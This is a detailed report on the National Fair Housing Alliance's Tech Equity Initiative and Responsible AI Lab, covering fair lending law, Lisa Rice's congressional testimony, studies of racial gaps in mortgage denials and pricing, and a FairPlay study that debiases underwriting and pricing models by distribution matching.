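# Lisa Rice and the National Fair Housing Alliance's Tech Equity Initiative

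## The founding of the initiative in 2021

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization, launched the Tech Equity Initiative in 2021 under its president and chief executive, Lisa Rice. The Alliance has since absorbed it into a larger unit, the Responsible AI Lab. The initiative aims to reduce discrimination by the software that mortgage lenders, home appraisers, insurers and landlords use. This software helps determine who gets a mortgage and at what interest rate, the appraised value of a house, and which applicant gets an apartment. The initiative's staff build and test methods for narrowing the gaps between groups in these decisions, audit existing systems, and press regulators for closer oversight.

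The Alliance was founded in 1988. It investigates complaints, files lawsuits, provides training, advises companies on compliance and campaigns on policy. It is also the trade association of local fair housing groups, and its *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022) puts its membership at more than 170. Rice told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2023) that the Alliance handles issues ranging from biased appraisals and redlining (the denial of loans or insurance to neighborhoods because of who lives there) to sexual harassment by landlords. She had expected to become a painter. At 15 she took an internship at the Toledo Fair Housing Center in Ohio. By her account, the center brought the country's first sexual harassment case under the Fair Housing Act and filed more redlining cases than the Department of Justice.

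### Two laws and two kinds of discrimination

The initiative relies on two federal statutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including loans for residential property. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers nearly all lending to individuals and businesses. Home mortgages fall under both. Both laws forbid discrimination based on race, national origin, religion, sex and certain other traits. People who share one of these traits form a protected group.

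Discrimination under these laws takes two forms. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender intentionally treats people differently because of a protected trait or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact does not require intent, or even that the lender considered the trait. Stephen Hayes (2021) set out the three-part test for disparate impact in *Equitable Algorithms*, his written testimony to a congressional task force on AI. Hayes is a partner at the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax and a former lawyer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending.

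1. A neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms members of a protected group.
2. The policy does not advance a legitimate interest.
3. The policy is not the least discriminatory way to serve that interest.

The policy is unlawful if the first condition and either of the other two are met, so a gap between groups does not by itself make it unlawful.

Suppose a lender's scoring model contains no information about race, yet the lender approves 70 of every 100 White applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants. The first condition holds. The lender then shows that the model predicts defaults well, which is a legitimate interest, so the second does not. But if the lender could replace one variable with another, predict defaults just as well and approve 60 of the Black applicants, the third condition holds and the original model breaks the law, though nobody meant any harm. (The figures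 are invented. Kareem Saleh, founder of the fairness-software company FairPlay, described a case of this shape at the same hearing.)

Hayes told the task force that banks with good testing programs already keep protected traits and close proxies out of their models, but that this does not remove the bias. Income, credit history and other information in a loan file still differ between groups, partly because of past discrimination. Reducing the bias therefore depends mostly on the third condition, and lawyers call the better model a less discriminatory alternative. With older statistical models, analysts looked for one by adding, dropping and swapping variables. Hayes thought that machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data on its own, makes the search more effective because there are more settings to adjust and computers can try many combinations.

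Saleh was less optimistic about what lenders did in practice. In the transcript of the House Financial Services Committee hearing *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), he said they usually took the credit score out of the model, ran it again and compared the results. The new model was almost always fairer but less profitable. Lenders also feared that searching for alternatives would become evidence that they had known of the bias, so most only wrote a justification for the existing model. If Saleh was right, a working demonstration that a lender could shrink the gap without losing accuracy would be more useful than another statement of the law, and the initiative set out to produce that demonstration.

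Federal agencies retreated from the disparate impact standard in 2025 and 2026, so the initiative's legal basis is weaker now than at its launch. Civil rights groups still defend the standard. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), for example, describes it as critical to holding AI accountable.

### From credit scores to Facebook

The Alliance's interest in automated decisions predates the initiative. According to its *Responsible AI Lab* program page, the Alliance first worked to prohibit or restrict discriminatory credit scores, insurance scores, pricing models, and underwriting models, which are used to decide whether to approve a loan. The Alliance wrote that account later, but there is earlier evidence of this interest. In 2013, Rice and Deidre Swesnik published a law review article on the discriminatory effects of credit scoring, which Hayes cited in the first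 footnote of his testimony.

The same page names a lawsuit against Facebook as the turning point. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) dates the complaint to March 27, 2018. Three other groups joined the Alliance as plaintiffs: the Fair Housing Justice Center, Housing Opportunities Project for Excellence and the Fair Housing Council of Greater San Antonio. According to their law firm, ECBAWM (2019), they alleged that Facebook had created ready-made lists that housing advertisers could use to exclude users from seeing an ad. Rice (2021) said in *Equitable Algorithms*, her testimony to the task force, that advertisers could choose an audience by gender, race or national origin.

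Facebook settled the case in March 2019, along with a string of similar suits over housing, credit and job ads, according to Eidelson and Frier's *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in ‘Historic’ Legal Accord* (2019). The Alliance and its three partners received $2.45 million. Facebook also agreed to create a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Advertisers using the portal could no longer target by age, gender, zip code or "cultural affinity", according to Insurance Journal's *Facing Bias Claims, Facebook Will Revamp Its Platform* (2019). The ACLU's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes* describes a related restriction on "Lookalike" audiences, which Facebook assembles by finding users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook would stop using age, gender, zip code and Facebook group membership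 to build them.

Rice listed eight changes. Besides the portal, the main ones were a page where any user could search all housing ads, regardless of whom the advertiser had targeted; a requirement that advertisers certify that they comply with anti-discrimination law; and permission for the plaintiffs to test the platform. Facebook also promised to train its employees in fair housing law and to bring in researchers to study unintended bias in its algorithms. The Alliance's questions and answers on the deal (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2019) gave deadlines of September 30, 2019 for the new ad process and December 31 for the search page.

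The central complaint was about options in a menu, which an engineer can delete and an outsider can check are gone. When a pricing model charges one group more, there is no such option to delete, and finding the cause takes data and people who can build models. Only the promised research into unintended bias touched on this harder problem, which became the initiative's main work two years later.

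### Launch, goals and targets

Rice referred to "our recently-launched Tech Equity Initiative" before the task force on May 7, 2021. A later release, National Fair Housing Alliance (2023), also dates the launch to 2021 but gives no month. Associations Now's *Housing Group Hosts Hackathon to Promote Tech Equity* (2023) dates the start of the Tech Equity Team to 2020. Both dates can be correct if the Alliance formed the team before it launched the initiative. The best estimate for the launch is early 2021.

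The program's page, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Tech Equity Initiative*, sets five goals:

- develop ways of removing bias from technology
- make AI tools more transparent and easier to explain
- advance research on reducing bias
- develop policies for more effective oversight
- support diversity, equity and inclusion in the tech field

Behind them stood a larger ambition, that regulators, developers and users of AI would all adopt the Alliance's "gold standard" of algorithmic fairness.

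The Alliance planned the technical work in two phases. In the first, the team would build a proof-of-concept tool for risk-based pricing, the practice of setting a borrower's interest rate by the estimated chance of default. The tool would debias pricing models by changing their data, training or outputs to shrink gaps between groups. It would cover both machine learning models and logistic regression, an old statistical method that converts a weighted sum of facts about a borrower into a probability. If the tool worked, it would show that lenders could offer fair prices to people of color, women and other underserved borrowers. In the second phase, the team would build a range of open-source debiasing tools, free for anyone to use and inspect, and work with civil rights groups, industry, regulators and universities on research and policy.

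The team did not follow that order. By the end of 2022 it had built five systems, but not the pricing tool. Four served the Alliance's own work: a pipeline for loading large datasets such as mortgage and census records, a program that extracts text from the hundreds of thousands of documents the Alliance receives in litigation, one that searches property websites for possible violations, and one that analyzes social media to help with outreach. The fifth, Frontdoor, was a website that matched renters with emergency rental assistance during the pandemic and helped them prepare the paperwork. By the Alliance's count, more than 10,000 people visited it and about 667 received cash, averaging $5,000 each, or about $3.3 million in total. Frontdoor did not remove bias from any system. The team had finished designing a debiasing toolkit, which was due to be completed in 2023.

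The 2022 impact statement also defined success in numbers. The Alliance took its figures for existing gaps in loan denials from research by the news outlet The Markup, and those for gaps in prices from research by economists at Berkeley.

| Measure | Gap in the 2022 statement | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of denial for applicants of color, compared with White applicants | 40–80 percent | 10–20 percent |
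| Extra interest for Black and Latino borrowers on purchase loans, compared with White and Asian borrowers | 5.6–8.63 basis points | below 2 basis points |

The denial figures are relative. If lenders turn down 10 of every 100 White applicants, a gap of 80 percent means they turn down 18 of every 100 comparable Black applicants, and the target would lower that to 11 or 12. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. On a $300,000 loan, 8.6 basis points add about $258 in interest in the first year, and 2 basis points add about $60. The figure 8.63 is almost certainly a misprint for 8.6 followed by a footnote number, because MPA's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds*, a trade-press report on the Berkeley research, gives the range as 5.6 to 8.6. A third target was to return to people of color most of the extra profit, 11 to 17 percent, that lenders make on purchase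 loans to them.

The Alliance set no deadline for any of these targets. The targets describe the whole US mortgage market, in which the initiative makes no loans and sets no prices. Lenders would have to adopt its methods widely before it could move either gap much. The denial gap can also shift for other reasons, such as changes in interest rates or in who applies, so a fall to 20 percent would be welcome but would not prove that the initiative had caused it.

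### Staff and money

The Alliance hired Michael Akinwumi, who has a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Alberta, to run the program. Civic Science Fellows' *Michael Segun Akinwumi* lists earlier work on machine learning, recommender systems and "governance engineering" for financial technology firms, banks and insurers, the industries whose models he would now examine. He was Chief Tech Equity Officer by September 13, 2021, when a release quoted him under that title (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2021). His entry as a 2024 fellow lists him as Chief Responsible AI Officer, and a later speaker biography, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Dr. Michael Akinwumi*, as Chief AI Officer and Head of the Responsible AI Lab.

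In 2022, Akinwumi's small team consisted of a data scientist, a data engineer, a cloud developer and two analysts. He had set up an internship program soon after arriving, and the Alliance later hired all three of its interns. If all three were still there in 2022, they made up more than half of his team.

The initiative's funding sources are only partly clear. The Alliance acknowledged sponsors in the impact statement but gave no budget or amounts. One small amount on record is the $20,000 that Frontdoor won in the Open Data for Good Grand Challenge, according to a December 2021 release (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2021). The Ford Foundation's *National Fair Housing Alliance* grant page shows $100,000 approved in June 2019, but that grant predated the initiative and was for a communications strategy to defend disparate impact. The Rita Allen Foundation funded Akinwumi's fellowship, hosted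 by Rutgers University, which supported his work on AI policy for state governments rather than the program as a whole.

There are hints that companies helped fund the initiative's first hackathon, a weekend programming contest in June 2023 with $40,000 in main prizes. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Winning Team Announced at NFHA's Inaugural Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023) thanks sponsors without naming them and shows a representative of Bilt Rewards, which runs a loyalty program for renters, presenting the top award. A photograph in Technical.ly's *Check out the winners* (2023) shows the runners-up holding a $15,000 check beside a Wells Fargo sign. Neither detail establishes who funded the prizes.

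Zillow, the property-listing company, says it supports the Alliance financially. Zillow publishes automated estimates of home values, and the initiative audits software of that type, known as automated valuation models. The funding gives the Alliance a reason to judge such products leniently, whether or not it does. But the support is for the organization as a whole, and Zillow does not tie it to this program.

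Donated data and methods probably matter more to the research than any of these sums. One of "the world's largest data providers", which the Alliance did not name, gave it mortgage records covering millions of consumers, and the team loaded 40 million records onto a new research platform. Without the provider's name, outsiders cannot judge whether it has a stake in the findings. FairPlay, which sells fairness software, supplied methods for the initiative's experiments, and its sales would benefit if those methods performed well.

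### The Responsible AI Lab

The initiative kept its name through the hackathon of 2023. Akinwumi's changed title in his 2024 fellowship entry suggests that the Alliance began to rename the work before the federal retreat of 2025. On its program page the Alliance now describes the Responsible AI Lab as something it established "with an initial focus on Tech Equity", which makes the original program the first chapter of a broader one. The Lab has five workstreams:

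- **Tech equity:** methods for giving people equitable access to housing when automated systems make the decisions.
- **Privacy:** technology that protects consumers' data while leaving enough access to it for testers to find bias.
- **Explainability:** consumers' right to an explanation of an automated decision, and techniques for producing one.
- **Reliability:** tests to ensure that only safe and valid systems come into use in housing.
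- **Controllability:** rules for when people should decide instead of software, for example where the data are poor.

Privacy and explainability can conflict with the first workstream. To test a model for racial gaps, an auditor needs to know or estimate the race of the people in the data, and privacy rules tend to restrict that kind of information. The models with the most room for a less discriminatory alternative can also be the hardest to explain to a rejected applicant.

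Much of the initiative's older work carried over to the Lab. The Lab's list of papers, published by the National Fair Housing Alliance as *Publications*, includes the initiative's audit framework, policy agenda for financial regulators and mortgage study with FairPlay. Newer papers range further from housing. One is about attempts to tell AI-generated text from human writing, and another is about the skills federal agencies should look for in a chief AI officer. Akinwumi's title no longer includes the word "equity," and neither does the name of the hackathon, which the Alliance planned to repeat in fall 2025 as the Responsible AI Hackathon. Diversity in the tech field, one of the five original goals, has no workstream of its own, and the numerical targets of 2022 do not appear on the Lab's program page.

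## Rice's argument to Congress for the program

Rice made her main early case for the initiative on May 7, 2021, before the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. She was one of five witnesses at an online hearing that lasted less than an hour and a half. Each had five minutes to speak, so most of the argument is in Rice's written testimony. It has five premises:

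1. Past discrimination shaped the data that developers use to build models.
2. The data leave out many people of color.
3. The people who build models have not learned how technology can discriminate.
4. Regulators are not equipped to catch the bias.
5. AI can also detect and reduce bias.

The last premise turns the argument from a case for restricting these systems into a case for building better ones, which the initiative set out to do. Rice compared the work to the development of coronavirus vaccines, in which scientists used a deadly germ to save lives.

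### What each remedy was for

Rice traced the bias in the data to federal housing policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which Congress created to save homeowners from foreclosure, treated race as a sign of lending risk. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default, built on that practice. By Rice's figures, the government backed more than $120 billion in mortgages from 1934 to 1962, and less than 2 percent of the loans went to people of color. The effects persist in family wealth, home values and credit records, and models learn from this data.

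Rice proposed checking for bias at every stage of a model's life, from the choice of data to monitoring after release. Such checks cannot undo past discrimination, but they can reveal less discriminatory alternatives. She pointed to the European Union's AI law, proposed about two weeks earlier, which classed credit scoring as high-risk and required checks for discrimination at each stage. US regulators had just asked for public comment on AI in finance and had put their fair lending questions at the end.

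Rice wanted better data on people missing from credit records. Payday lenders and check cashers do not report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, so a customer who pays them on time can still have no credit score. She told the task force that almost 40 percent of Black adults in Detroit were "credit invisible." According to the hearing transcript, Melissa Koide, who runs the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, said that traditional methods could not score nearly 30 percent of African Americans and Hispanics nationally, compared with 16 percent of Whites and Asians.

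Rejections leave another gap in the data, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Statisticians can estimate this with methods called reject inference, but Rice conceded that some of these are hard to justify rigorously. She suggested an experiment in which lenders would approve a fraction of the applicants they normally decline and share the risk by a formula. If those borrowers repaid as reliably as everyone else, the lenders would know that the rejections had been mistakes and would have real records for retraining their models. Rice also asked Congress to encourage agencies to release more loan-level data from the national mortgage databases and survey, so that outsiders could look for bias.

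Rice answered the third premise by proposing training and diverse teams. To support training, she cited fairness tools from Google and Microsoft, whose developers had studied the subject. To support diversity, she described how the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini discovered bias in face recognition when the software failed on her own face. That example does not apply well to lending, because an engineer cannot tell from one loan application whether a model treats a whole group worse. Rice replied, in effect, that employees of color can recognize from experience when a variable will work against people like them. She said the Alliance had seen lenders and insurers design fairer systems as they diversified, but she gave no measurements.

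Rice told the committee's chairwoman, Maxine Waters, that regulators lacked the staff and resources to diagnose these systems. She said that scoring and pricing software had produced biased results for decades, and that people were discovering this partly by using AI. She wanted training for regulators as well as developers. She also asked Congress to have its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, review fair lending oversight for the first time since 1996.

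### A feedback loop in mortgage prices

In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the data from which it later learns. Rice's simplest example was an ad featuring a Black man, which a platform shows mostly to men. More men click on it because more men see it, and the platform then shows it to even more men. Her mortgage example has more steps:

1. Segregation leaves many Black and Latino borrowers in areas with few banks.
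2. With fewer banks nearby, they compare fewer offers.
3. A pricing system designed to maximize profit detects that they shop around less and quotes them a higher rate.
4. They pay more than other borrowers who pose the same risk.

Rice presented the third step as a hypothesis. The steps she described run in one direction. They would form a loop if the system recorded that these borrowers accepted the higher rate and used that record to charge them more next time, but she did not spell out that step.

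The example is still useful because comparing fewer offers does not make someone a worse credit risk. A lender has a much weaker defense for charging more to someone who did not visit a second bank than to someone who is more likely to default. Removing race from the model would not help, since the model can produce the same result without it.

### The $765 million overcharge

Rice said that biased pricing cost Black and Latino borrowers $765 million a year. She took the figure from a 2019 draft by economists and legal scholars at Berkeley. The published version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), covers loans insured by the FHA or bought and guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. The researchers found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others of equal risk, particularly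 in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The guarantees make this comparison possible because someone else bears most of the loss from a default, so a lender that has paid the guarantee fee has little reason to charge two borrowers different rates.

In the published version, the cost was "over $450 million yearly," about 40 percent less than in the draft. Rice kept using the draft's figure in her *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI and in both of her 2024 testimonies, *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* to a Senate subcommittee and *AI Innovation Explored* to the House Financial Services Committee.

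She also attributed too much of the cost to software. In the 2023 statement she blamed the whole sum on "discriminatory automated mortgage pricing systems," but the total covers both traditional lenders and fintech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms. Rice often quoted the researchers' remark that algorithms had not removed discrimination but "may have shifted the mode." The MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?*, a trade-press summary of an early draft, reports that minority borrowers paid an extra 5.3 basis points at fintech lenders and 5.6 at all lenders. In the final version, the fintech gap was similar to that of other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller on some FHA loans. Automation had not eliminated the overcharge, but there is no sign that it had increased it.

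In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Federal Reserve study of data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found an even smaller unexplained price gap of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. The unexplained gap in upfront fees was another $40 and $80, respectively. By that estimate, the market was already close to the Alliance's target of less than 2 basis points before the initiative began.

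### Denials and the missing credit scores

Three months after the hearing, The Markup published the analysis of loan denials that the Alliance later used as its baseline. It covered more than 2 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in 2019 and held 17 factors constant. Martinez and Kirchner reported in *The secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms* that, compared with similar White applicants, lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants, 70 percent more likely to reject Native American applicants, 50 percent more likely to reject Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40 percent more likely to reject Latino applicants. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) reports disparities in 89 metropolitan areas. In Chicago, lenders were 150 percent more likely to deny Black applicants.

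Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The Markup used the loan-level records that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and the public version does not include scores. The omission matters because Black applicants' scores average more than 40 points below those of White applicants, according to Bhutta and colleagues.

These economists had the confidential version of the data, which included credit scores. They could also see the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal agencies, which are not allowed to use race or neighborhood. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After the economists accounted for credit scores, debts, down payments and the software's recommendations, the gap with White applicants was 2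 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues then tested whether the remaining gap reflected discrimination. They reasoned that if minority applicants were weaker on something the data did not show, such as cash reserves, the gap should be largest at the strictest lenders. They measured strictness by how often a lender rejected White applicants with given characteristics. The gap followed the predicted pattern and was close to zero at the least strict lenders. Stricter lenders' loans also tended to perform better than their borrowers' recorded traits would predict. They concluded that the 1 to 2 points overstate disparate treatment. The *Journal of Finance* version (2025) has the same estimate.

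*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, another Federal Reserve paper, from the Minneapolis Fed, found somewhat larger gaps of 2.9 percentage points for Black applicants, 2.2 for Asian applicants and 1.5 for Latino applicants. Lenders denied only 3.8 percent of all applications in that sample, so the gap for Black applicants equals about three-quarters of the overall denial rate. By contrast, a 2-point gap on top of a White denial rate of 8 or 9 percent is an increase of roughly a quarter. The Markup's 80 percent is therefore probably too high for the market as a whole, but the better data still show a gap.

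These results do not contradict Rice's premise about history. Bhutta and colleagues looked only for disparate treatment by lenders, and they note that differences in credit risk can themselves come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market. They also see a possible disparate impact problem where lenders apply stricter standards than the government's software requires, since the government bears most of the risk. They differ from Rice on the remedy, because they think tougher enforcement of fair lending law can do little more to narrow denial gaps, while better credit-history data and financial education might. That view supports Rice's proposals on data more than her call for closer supervision. The researchers also needed confidential records to find out how much the missing scores mattered, which is a good argument for the wider data access she wanted.

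### Upstart and the worry about overregulation

Dave Girouard, the chief executive of Upstart, told the task force that a more accurate model widens access by itself. Upstart's software evaluates applicants for banks and credit unions, using information such as education and employment as well as credit history. Its own study of credit bureau data had found that 83 percent of Americans had never defaulted on a loan, but that only 45 percent had access to bank-quality credit. A model that could identify the reliable borrowers shut out by their scores would approve more people at lower rates. Girouard gave these results, each compared with a traditional model:

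| Borrowers | Increase in approvals | Reduction in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32 percent | almost 3.5 percentage points |
| Near-prime (slightly weak credit) | 86 percent | more than 5 points |
| Black | 34 percent | 4 points |

If the figures are right, many Black borrowers gained. But the gap in approval rates between groups could still have widened, because approvals rose by almost the same proportion for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the traditional model approved 40 of every 100 White applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. Raising the first number by 32 percent (the overall increase, used here in place of the White one) and the second by 34 percent gives about 53 and 40. About ten more Black applicants per 100 get loans, but the gap grows from 10 to about 13. Upstart's loans also averaged only $10,000 to $12,000, so its results may not apply to mortgages.

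Representative Ayanna Pressley challenged Girouard on the use of education data. Consumer advocates had reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more for loans, other things being equal. Girouard disputed their conclusions and said that education data improved access for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Hayes, whose firm was monitoring Upstart under an agreement with the advocates, said he had no view yet but warned that a model using such data can reproduce the education system's racial disparities.

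Representative Trey Hollingsworth argued that the market was already pushing in the right direction, since lenders make money by finding more creditworthy borrowers. His argument is fair for approvals but weaker for prices, because a lender can profit by charging more to people who do not shop around, as in Rice's mortgage example.

The task force's senior Republican, Anthony Gonzalez, warned that overregulation could have "a chilling effect" on useful technology. But his exchange with Girouard ended closer to Rice's position. Upstart had spent years working with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to get a no-action letter, which gave it some clarity where the rules were ambiguous. Gonzalez asked whether the bureau could do the same for 100 companies. Girouard said it could not, and that wide use of these models would require legislation or rules to standardize testing for bias. Gonzalez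 agreed. Girouard also wanted a separate system to watch for bias in every model. He complained that oversight was inconsistent, since banks answer to at least four regulators and two supervisors at the same agency can give different answers.

### From credit scores to civil rights

In 2021 Rice mostly discussed credit, but also touched on tenant screening, policing and face recognition. By the Senate forum in October 2023, she was calling AI "the new civil and human rights frontier." Her statement condensed her earlier remedies into a short list and added a call for comprehensive federal legislation. The law would fund civil rights groups, train federal workers, expand access to data and broadband, and hold foreign technology to US civil rights standards.

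The January 2024 testimony returned to housing but covered far more of it, including rent-setting software, insurance, home valuation, zoning and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Rice defined AI broadly enough to include any computer system that finds patterns or makes predictions from data or fixed rules, such as the credit-scoring formula that Fair, Isaac and Company developed in 1958. The broad definition had a practical purpose, since a law aimed only at newer machine learning would miss the older systems that still decide many applications.

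The evidence for Rice's wider case is uneven. She cited reports that RealPage's software, which uses landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors, pushes rents up. That is mainly an antitrust problem that affects all tenants, though she argued that it also shuts out people who pay with housing vouchers. In 2021 she cited CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product that counted arrests without convictions, as an example of what happens when companies do not test for bias. In her July 2024 testimony, she acknowledged that a court had since found CrimSAFE's maker, CoreLogic, not liable for discrimination.

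Rice's figures for home values are hard to reconcile. In 2021 she cited a finding that homes in mostly Black neighborhoods were appraised at 23 percent less than comparable homes in mostly White ones, which makes homes in the White neighborhoods about 30 percent more valuable. In 2024 she cited research that put the difference at nearly 250 percent, and in July she added an estimate that homes in Black neighborhoods were undervalued by 43 percent. These studies must be measuring different things, but she did not explain how they differ. She also said in both 2024 testimonies that roughly one-third of Black and Latino people had no credit score, citing a 2016 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau paper.

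Experiments offer firmer support for her concern about language models. Donald Bowen and three colleagues gave the models real loan applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. This design isolates the effect of the software, which the Berkeley study could not do. It does not show that lenders use language models this way, and Rice said in January 2024 that it was unclear how lenders were using them.

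The tone of the argument also changed. Rice's 2021 testimony opened with the harm that algorithms could do, while both 2024 testimonies opened with AI's potential to lower costs and raise productivity before turning to its dangers, although the July one gave a long account of discriminatory laws. Rice had already appealed to growth in 2021, when she closed with an estimate that ending racial inequality would add $5 trillion to the US economy over five years, and in 2023, when she said that inequality had cost $16 trillion over 20 years. Both numbers come from a 2020 Citigroup report on racial gaps across the whole economy, so fairer lending software could recover only part of either amount.

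## The mortgage experiments and the audit framework

The initiative's technical work began in 2022, when Akinwumi's team reviewed nine open-source fairness toolkits, collections of code for measuring bias in a model and sometimes reducing it. Seven of the nine could only diagnose bias, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's 2022 impact statement. The team then tested three on HMDA data: IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and scikit-fairness.

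Its main finding was that each toolkit could pursue only one objective at a time, such as narrowing the gap for a single group. A lender has several, because it must predict who will default without discriminating against Black, Hispanic or female applicants. A model adjusted only to approve more Black applicants might rely on something like the presence of a co-borrower, which could hurt women who apply alone. Other researchers had noticed the same limitation. *Developing a novel fair-loan-predictor through a multi-sensitive debiasing pipeline* (2021), a paper on mortgage lending, reports that little work had dealt with several protected traits together.

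The finding was probably too sweeping even in 2022. Fairlearn's main training method looks for the most accurate model that keeps a chosen gap under a set limit, which comes close to a joint objective. The Alliance also reported that none of the tools measured disparate impact, yet AI Fairness 360 includes an algorithm called Disparate Impact Remover. The team may have meant the full legal test, which also considers business need. The Alliance listed the toolkit Aequitas as diagnostic only, but a later paper, *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024), describes a new module that trains models for fairness and tunes their settings.

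### The FairPlay study

The Alliance wanted a technique that could serve several objectives at once, and it tested one with FairPlay. Merrill, Jones and colleagues (2024) published the results, labeled preliminary, in April 2024 in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*.

Both partners had a stake in the outcome. FairPlay, which sells fairness software, employed four of the seven authors, and its data scientists built all the models. The Alliance's staff obtained and cleaned the data, set up the computing and reviewed the code. The Wells Fargo Foundation, the charitable arm of a large mortgage lender, funded the work. The data came from CoreLogic, the maker of CrimSAFE and probably the provider that the Alliance had declined to name in 2022.

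The dataset joined HMDA records to CoreLogic's loan performance records and covered about 3.8 million loans from 1987 to 2021. The team used only the loans from 2010 to 2016, analyzing 3.2 million nationwide and, separately, 65,250 records from Los Angeles. They trained the models on loans from 2010 to 2014 and tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016.

The baseline underwriting model was a small neural network that predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind on payments within four years. Its inputs included the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the borrower's debts relative to income and the type of property, but not race or sex. The baseline pricing model predicted the interest rate the borrower had received. The team also built a simpler linear version of each model.

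Distribution matching changes how such a model learns:

1. The network scores the loans in the training data.
2. The software measures the prediction error, meaning how far the scores are from what actually happened.
3. It sorts the scores by race and sex and measures how far each protected group's distribution lies from that of White borrowers or of men.
4. It multiplies each of these distances by a weight and adds them to the prediction error.
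5. It adjusts the network to reduce the total, and the cycle starts again.

The quantity that the training reduces is therefore:

total = prediction error + w₁·D(Black, White) + w₂·D(Hispanic, White) + w₃·D(Native American, White) + w₄·D(women, men)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If P and Q are the shares of each group at every score, and M is the average of P and Q, then:

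D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

D is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In that case the same share of both groups clears any cutoff the lender picks, so the approval gap disappears. The weights (w) set how strongly training favors a lower D. Reducing D to zero could make the model less accurate if the groups default at different rates, so the team ran 100 trials for each type of model to find a good balance between accuracy and a low D.

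The method can cover another group by adding a term to the sum, which addresses the complaint about the toolkits. It is also simpler than a popular alternative in which a second network competes with the first during training, a process that can be slow and unstable. In principle, the method can also learn from rejected applications, because the distance terms need only a score, not a repayment record, but CoreLogic's data contained no rejected applications.

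The data contained no denials, which also made fairness harder to measure. The team used the approval ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by that of White applicants. To calculate it, the team treated the riskiest sixth of the loans as denied. For accuracy, it used a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of borrowers by risk. The price gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted rates, divided by the overall spread of rates.

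| Model | Approval ratio, baseline | With matching | Price gap, baseline | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, linear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| US, neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Los Angeles, neural network | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The accuracy of the underwriting models stayed at 0.80 nationwide and 0.85 in Los Angeles. The pricing models were as accurate as before or slightly better.

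The headline result, a 13 percent reduction in underwriting disparity, comes from the national neural network. The 13 percent is the increase in the ratio of Black to White approval rates, from 0.75 to 0.85, and the gap between those rates shrinks by more. For example, if a hypothetical lender with 100 White and 100 Black applicants approves 80 White applicants, it approves 60 Black applicants at a ratio of 0.75 and 68 at 0.85. The gap falls from 20 to 12, or by 40 percent, whereas a 13 percent cut in the gap would have left it at about 17.

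The team also rounded every score to the nearest 0.05, so the ratio could have grown by anywhere from about 6 to 21 percent, and the rounding could hide a small loss of accuracy. The study's charts provide better evidence, because in them Merrill and colleagues found many fairer models whose accuracy matched the baseline to two decimal places.

The pricing half of the study offers weaker evidence, although the initiative had set out in 2021 to prove that fair pricing was possible. The reported reduction of 20 percent roughly fits the national neural network, whose gap fell by 22 percent, but the Los Angeles network did not improve. The data left out the prevailing Treasury bond rate, which lenders use to set mortgage rates, and the researchers found the pricing models hard to interpret. More fundamentally, the models learned to reproduce the rates that lenders had charged, so a model could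 score as accurate by copying an overcharge.

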